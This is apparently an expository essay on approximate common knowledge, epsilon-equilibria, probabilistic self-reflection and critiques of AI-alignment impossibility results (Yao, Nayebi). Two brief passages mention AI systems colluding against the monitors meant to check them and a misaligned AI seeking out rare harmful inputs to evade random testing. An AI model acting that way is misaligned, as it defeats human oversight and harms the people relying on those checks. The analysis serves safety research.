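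3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, either that message went missing (probability ε) or Joanna's reply did (probability (1−ε)ε). The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2−ε), or 50.25%, and Joanna then chooses A by step 2. Choosing B would pay Lizzi at most about −1.02 on average, so she chooses A.
4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, the same calculation applies to her, because Lizzi chooses A in step 3.

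The same argument applies for any number of messages. If ε is one in a million, the computers exchange about a million messages on average, and both players still choose A.

Making ε smaller doesn't help, because it makes both explanations for a missing reply less likely by almost the same factor. A player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other player is one step behind. *Faulty Communication* finds that the same failure occurs with more realistic message timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

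The failure depends on the payoffs. If there is an opportunity, choosing B is worthwhile only if the other player chooses B with probability at least 2/3. If the penalty for choosing B alone were 1 instead of 4, a probability of 1/3 would be enough. Lizzi's 49.75% in step 3 would meet that threshold, and both players could choose B whenever their computers had sent at least one message.

With the original penalty, following this rule would still be only a small mistake. Lizzi would regret it only when her computer had sent exactly one message, which happens in about 1% of games and lowers her payoff by about 1.02 on average. Her expected regret is therefore about 0.01 per game, while each player would get at least 0.95 more per game than by always choosing A.

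### A better kind of "almost"

After a hundred messages, each player knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. This seems close to common knowledge only if we measure closeness by the number of levels. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) keeps all the levels but lets the players be less than certain. A fact is common p-belief if both players believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that they both do, and so on without end.

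We can check this without going through infinitely many levels. It is enough to find an event that has happened and that, whenever it happens, leads both players to assign a probability of at least p to the event itself and to the fact in question.

Suppose a single broadcast, and no other message, announces the opportunity and reaches each player independently with probability 0.99. A player who receives it is 99% sure that the other did too. "Both players received the broadcast" is therefore an event of the required kind, and when it happens the opportunity is common 0.99-belief. Since B requires only 2/3 confidence, each player can choose B whenever they receive the broadcast, and they then coordinate in 98% of opportunities.

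If the broadcast misses each player with probability ε, this works for any ε up to a third, and coordination fails in at most 2ε of opportunities, so the guarantee is again stable under small departures. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion for a mediator who informs both players symmetrically.

Oyama (2015) gives a proof of the general result in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*. Suppose each player does best by playing her part in some plan whenever she assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the plan whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. The proof requires a player to follow the plan if she assigns probability at least p to the payoffs being common p-belief, and lets her choose freely otherwise. A player who is required to follow the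 plan then assigns probability at least p to the others being required to as well, so following it is her best choice even without the requirement. The theorem shows only that coordination is possible, and the players in the broadcast example could also both choose A every time.

In the email game, the opportunity is never common p-belief for any p of a half or more, however many messages arrive, because the computers send confirmations. If they sent only Lizzi's first message, she would be 99% sure that Joanna had received it, and both could choose B in 99% of opportunities. With confirmations, Lizzi has reason to doubt that Joanna received the message whenever a reply is missing. Joanna has to allow for that doubt, Lizzi has to allow for Joanna's, and so on.

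Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that another plausible definition also fails. Someone p-believes a claim if they give it a probability of at least p. A fact is iterated p-belief if Lizzi p-believes it, p-believes that Joanna p-believes it, p-believes that Joanna p-believes that Lizzi p-believes it, and so on, and if the same holds with the two players swapped. Each condition concerns one chain of beliefs, while common p-belief requires confidence in what both players believe at once. If p is 1, the two definitions agree, because someone who is certain of two claims is certain of both together. But someone who gives each of two claims a probability of 0.9 may give only 0.8 to both being true.

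For any p below 1, Morris constructs a case where a fact is almost always iterated p-belief but is never common belief at any fixed level above a half. The players then never coordinate on the better action. The two definitions are closer when there are few possible states. With n states, iterated belief at level 1 − (1−p)/2ⁿ guarantees common p-belief, but for p = 0.9 and twenty states, that level is about 0.9999999.

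### Approximate agreement

Common p-belief also gives a stable version of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on agreement. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Monderer and Samet proved that if the new probabilities are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1−p). Morris reports that Zvika Neeman improved this bound to 1−p, so under common 0.95-belief the two probabilities can differ by at most five percentage points.

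To prove the bound, suppose Lizzi assigns the disputed event probability q₁ whenever some event F₁ happens, and Joanna assigns it q₂ whenever F₂ happens. Common p-belief lets us choose F₁ and F₂ so that each has probability at least p given the other. Let m be the probability of the disputed event when F₁ and F₂ both happen. Since q₁ is an average over F₁, and at least a share p of F₁ also lies in F₂, q₁ is at most pm + (1−p). By the same reasoning, q₂ is at least pm. The difference is therefore at most 1−p.

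Morris shows that agreement needs even less than common p-belief. It is enough that the players would have common p-belief if they ignored some of their information. The confirmations that prevent coordination in the email game therefore don't prevent agreement, since the players could ignore them. Aumann's assumption that everyone starts with the same probabilities still has to hold exactly.

### Cooperation with a known last round

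A small error removes a guarantee in the email game and an impossibility in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose two players play 100 rounds of the prisoners' dilemma and both know it. In the last round, defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every equilibrium of such a game leads to defection in every round, although people who play it often cooperate.

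In 1980, the economist Roy Radner considered players who are satisfied with coming close to their best reply (*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, republished 2009). Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. A player who defects in round 100 gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A player who defects in round 99 also gains 2, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in the last round, which cancels the gain. Defecting any earlier lowers the player's total. A player can therefore gain at most 2 over the whole game, or 0.02 per round. If players ignore gains of 0.02 per round, they can cooperate in all 100 rounds.

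For a game of fixed length, the impossibility still holds under a very small tolerance. In the last round in which anyone cooperates, a player who cooperates would gain at least 1 by defecting, because both players defect in all later rounds anyway. If players don't randomise, a tolerance below 0.01 per round therefore rules out all cooperation over 100 rounds. But this margin is inversely proportional to the length of the game. Over 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.0002 is enough to allow full cooperation.

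How we measure the tolerance also matters. The players above judge their strategies by the average over the whole game, so a gain of 2 from defecting in round 100 counts as only 0.02. If they reconsidered in each round and ignored only gains of up to 0.02 in the rest of the game, they would defect in round 100, and the backward argument would apply as before.

Radner's paper is about cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit production. A cartel can last for any given time if the industry lasts long enough relative to its number of firms, but if there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every outcome is close to ordinary competition. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. The exact theorem is therefore not a reliable basis for ruling out collusion,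 whether between firms or between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

### A system that describes its own beliefs

Another impossibility result concerns systems that reason about themselves. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it was not true.

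Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Let P be the probability a system assigns to each sentence, and suppose its language has a symbol for P. Ideally, the system would know its own probabilities exactly.

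A system with coherent probabilities can't always be certain of the exact probabilities it assigns. Suppose it were, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1", where P(G) is the probability the system assigns to G. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that P(G) is 1, so it is certain that G is false and P(G) must be 0. If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of that, so it is certain that G is true and P(G) must be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

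Christiano and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement slightly. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system must be certain that it does. The system then knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not necessarily exactly. P(G) can now be 1 without contradiction. The system is certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, while also believing that P(G) is below 1 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any positive fraction.

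The proof that such a P exists starts with an arbitrary P and forms the set of all probability assignments that are certain of every correct statement of this kind about P. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some P belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute this P. The system also can't be certain of the general principle that it knows its own probabilities this well, because that would bring back a contradiction.

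The exact requirement is impossible to satisfy, but relaxing it by any amount, however small, makes it possible. Similarly, no number is both at most 0 and greater than 0, but raising the upper limit by any amount allows one. The system's error is tiny only as a difference between its probabilities and what it believes about them. It is still certain of a false sentence about itself, because it is certain of G, which is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1", when P(G) is exactly 1.

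Some error of this sort is unavoidable. For any P that the language can describe, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) is less than 1/2, G is true and should have probability 1. Otherwise, G is false and should have probability 0. In both cases, P(G) is wrong by at least 1/2. So Tarski's impossibility result is robust if we measure error against the truth.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem in a similar way to prove that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. If a formula could, the sentences with probability 1 would define truth.

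### Do impossibilities carry over to small errors?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning can't produce perfectly safe AI. Yao answers the objection that nobody needs perfect safety with the "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem", which is supposed to extend impossibility results from zero error to any positive error.

In Yao's setting, a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determines a policy. A measure μ gives the size of any set of such lists, as length or volume does. Each policy has a safety loss of zero or more, and it is ε-safe if its loss is at most ε. An impossibility theorem for perfect safety must meet four conditions:

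- IC1, parameter dependence: its proof uses only properties of the parameters θ, and never the special value ε = 0.
- IC2, measure compatibility: every set and function in its proof is Borel-measurable, a technical condition that lets μ assign sizes to the sets involved.
- IC3, continuous degradation: if a sequence of parameters approaches θ, the losses of their policies approach the loss of θ's policy.
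- IC4, universal quantification: it concludes that all policies in some measurable set are unsafe, and this set has the same measure as the whole parameter space.

The theorem then states that for every ε above zero, the set of ε-safe policies has measure zero.

This conclusion can't be right. Yao suggests measuring the loss as the share of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely, which is never more than 1. Every policy is therefore 1-safe, so for ε = 1 the conclusion would imply that the whole parameter space has measure zero.

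The theorem still fails when restricted to small ε. Suppose a policy has a single parameter between 0 and 1, and its loss equals that parameter. Only the policy at 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has zero length, but the 0.01-safe policies make up 1% of the range. This example meets IC2, IC3 and IC4.

IC3 works against the theorem. If a policy's loss is below ε, continuity implies that every sufficiently similar policy also has a loss below ε. In an ordinary parameter space, these policies fill a region with positive volume, so the ε-safe policies can have measure zero only if no policy has a loss below ε. That is a much stronger claim than that perfect safety has measure zero.

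Only IC1 could exclude the counterexample, because the proof that a single point has no length uses the fact that ε is zero. But a proof that never uses that fact already covers positive errors, which makes the theorem unnecessary. On a looser reading, IC1 doesn't exclude the counterexample.

Yao's proof contains two mistakes that explain the false conclusion. Yao first claims that for any ε there is a smaller positive number δ for which the δ-safe policies have measure zero, and cites a "Lemma A.3". But item A.3 in the paper's appendix is an axiom about training paths, which doesn't imply this. Yao then claims that every ε-safe policy is also δ-safe. The reverse is true, because δ is the stricter standard. In the one-parameter example, a policy with a loss of 0.008 is 0.01-safe but not 0.005-safe.

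Radner's tolerance provides another counterexample. Suppose each player cooperates in round t with probability θₜ if nobody has defected yet, and defects otherwise. The 100 probabilities are the parameters, and the loss is the most that a player could gain per round by switching strategy. The loss is zero only if θ₁ is zero, so that both players defect from the start, and these settings have zero volume in the 100-dimensional parameter space. But a tolerance of 0.021 allows full cooperation and all settings close enough to it, which together have positive volume.

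One of Yao's simulations also conflicts with the theorem. In it, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 0.01. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

A set of safe policies with positive volume can still be extremely small. If the loss is the distance from a single perfect policy at the centre of a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, the policies with a loss of at most 0.5 fill only about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the ball. Developers train policies instead of choosing them at random, so a tiny volume alone doesn't make safe policies hard to find. But Yao argues that people will demand ever smaller errors as AI becomes more capable, so it matters how quickly the safe region shrinks. The inheritance theorem doesn't give this rate. Finding it would require an error bound for each result, such as the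 bounds that Mossel and Keller proved for Arrow's theorem.

A separate result by Yao allows for error. Suppose a policy takes m-bit inputs and is unsafe on exactly those that make a certain logical formula false. If any input makes the formula false, the share of unsafe inputs is at least 2⁻ᵐ. Checking whether that share is at most ε, for some ε below 2⁻ᵐ, therefore determines whether the formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

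The result covers only tiny error tolerances. Yao says that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the region shrinks as m grows, and the proof covers this tolerance only up to m = 29. At that size there are about 540 million inputs, and a computer could test them all. For larger tolerances, testing randomly chosen inputs is often enough. If a policy passes 300 such tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of inputs.

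Yao replies that a low average failure rate is not very reassuring, because a capable AI with bad goals would seek out the rare inputs on which it can do harm. This is a serious objection to random testing, for the same reason that a reward model with a low average error can be dangerous to optimise. It supports measuring worst-case safety, but it doesn't show that a result proving zero error impossible still holds when a small error is allowed.

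### Agreement within a margin from the start

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for approximation error in its original theorem, so the result doesn't have to be inherited from an exact version. A group of N human and AI agents must agree about M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different probabilities, see different evidence and exchange messages. They succeed on an objective if, for every pair of agents, the probability that their expected scores are within ε of each other is more than 1−δ.

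Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication requires at least a constant times

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Allowing an error of 0.1 instead of 0.001 reduces this bound only to a third, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound also falls to zero as ε approaches 1, as it should, because scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. Yao's conclusion, by contrast, stays the same however large ε is.

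Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula alone supports this only if the number of objectives, M, is enormous, because the bound is proportional to M. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound for 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01 is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

The true cost could be much higher. Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds, using at most a constant times

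M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the largest number of possible states for any objective. In the same example, with δ = 0.01, the second term is 10²⁴. The two results therefore leave a very wide range for the cost of agreement in general.

For a narrower class of methods, Nayebi proves a lower bound closer to this upper bound. It is a constant times M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. If D is a million and ν is 0.1, Dν is 100,000, while log(1/ε) is less than 7 for ε = 0.01, so allowing more error hardly reduces the bound.

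The large term in this bound arises because the methods in this class first establish an exactly common prior, a single set of starting probabilities for everyone, and only then look for approximate agreement. Agents that settled for nearly equal priors might avoid much of that term, but the bound doesn't cover them.

A similar problem affects Nayebi's result for agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their starting beliefs differ by ν, the agents need about 1/ν samples in some cases before the first message. Nayebi sets ν to about e⁻ᴰ, which makes the number of samples exponential in the number of states. But beliefs this close already give the agents almost identical expected scores before they see any evidence, so the agents agree to within any realistic ε.

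The samples matter if the agents need to agree about a state that almost never occurs, such as a rare disaster. Under the ε and δ criterion, they can disagree about such states if the states' total probability is below δ. Nayebi therefore recommends setting separate error limits for the situations that matter most for safety and testing those directly, instead of trying to cover every situation equally.
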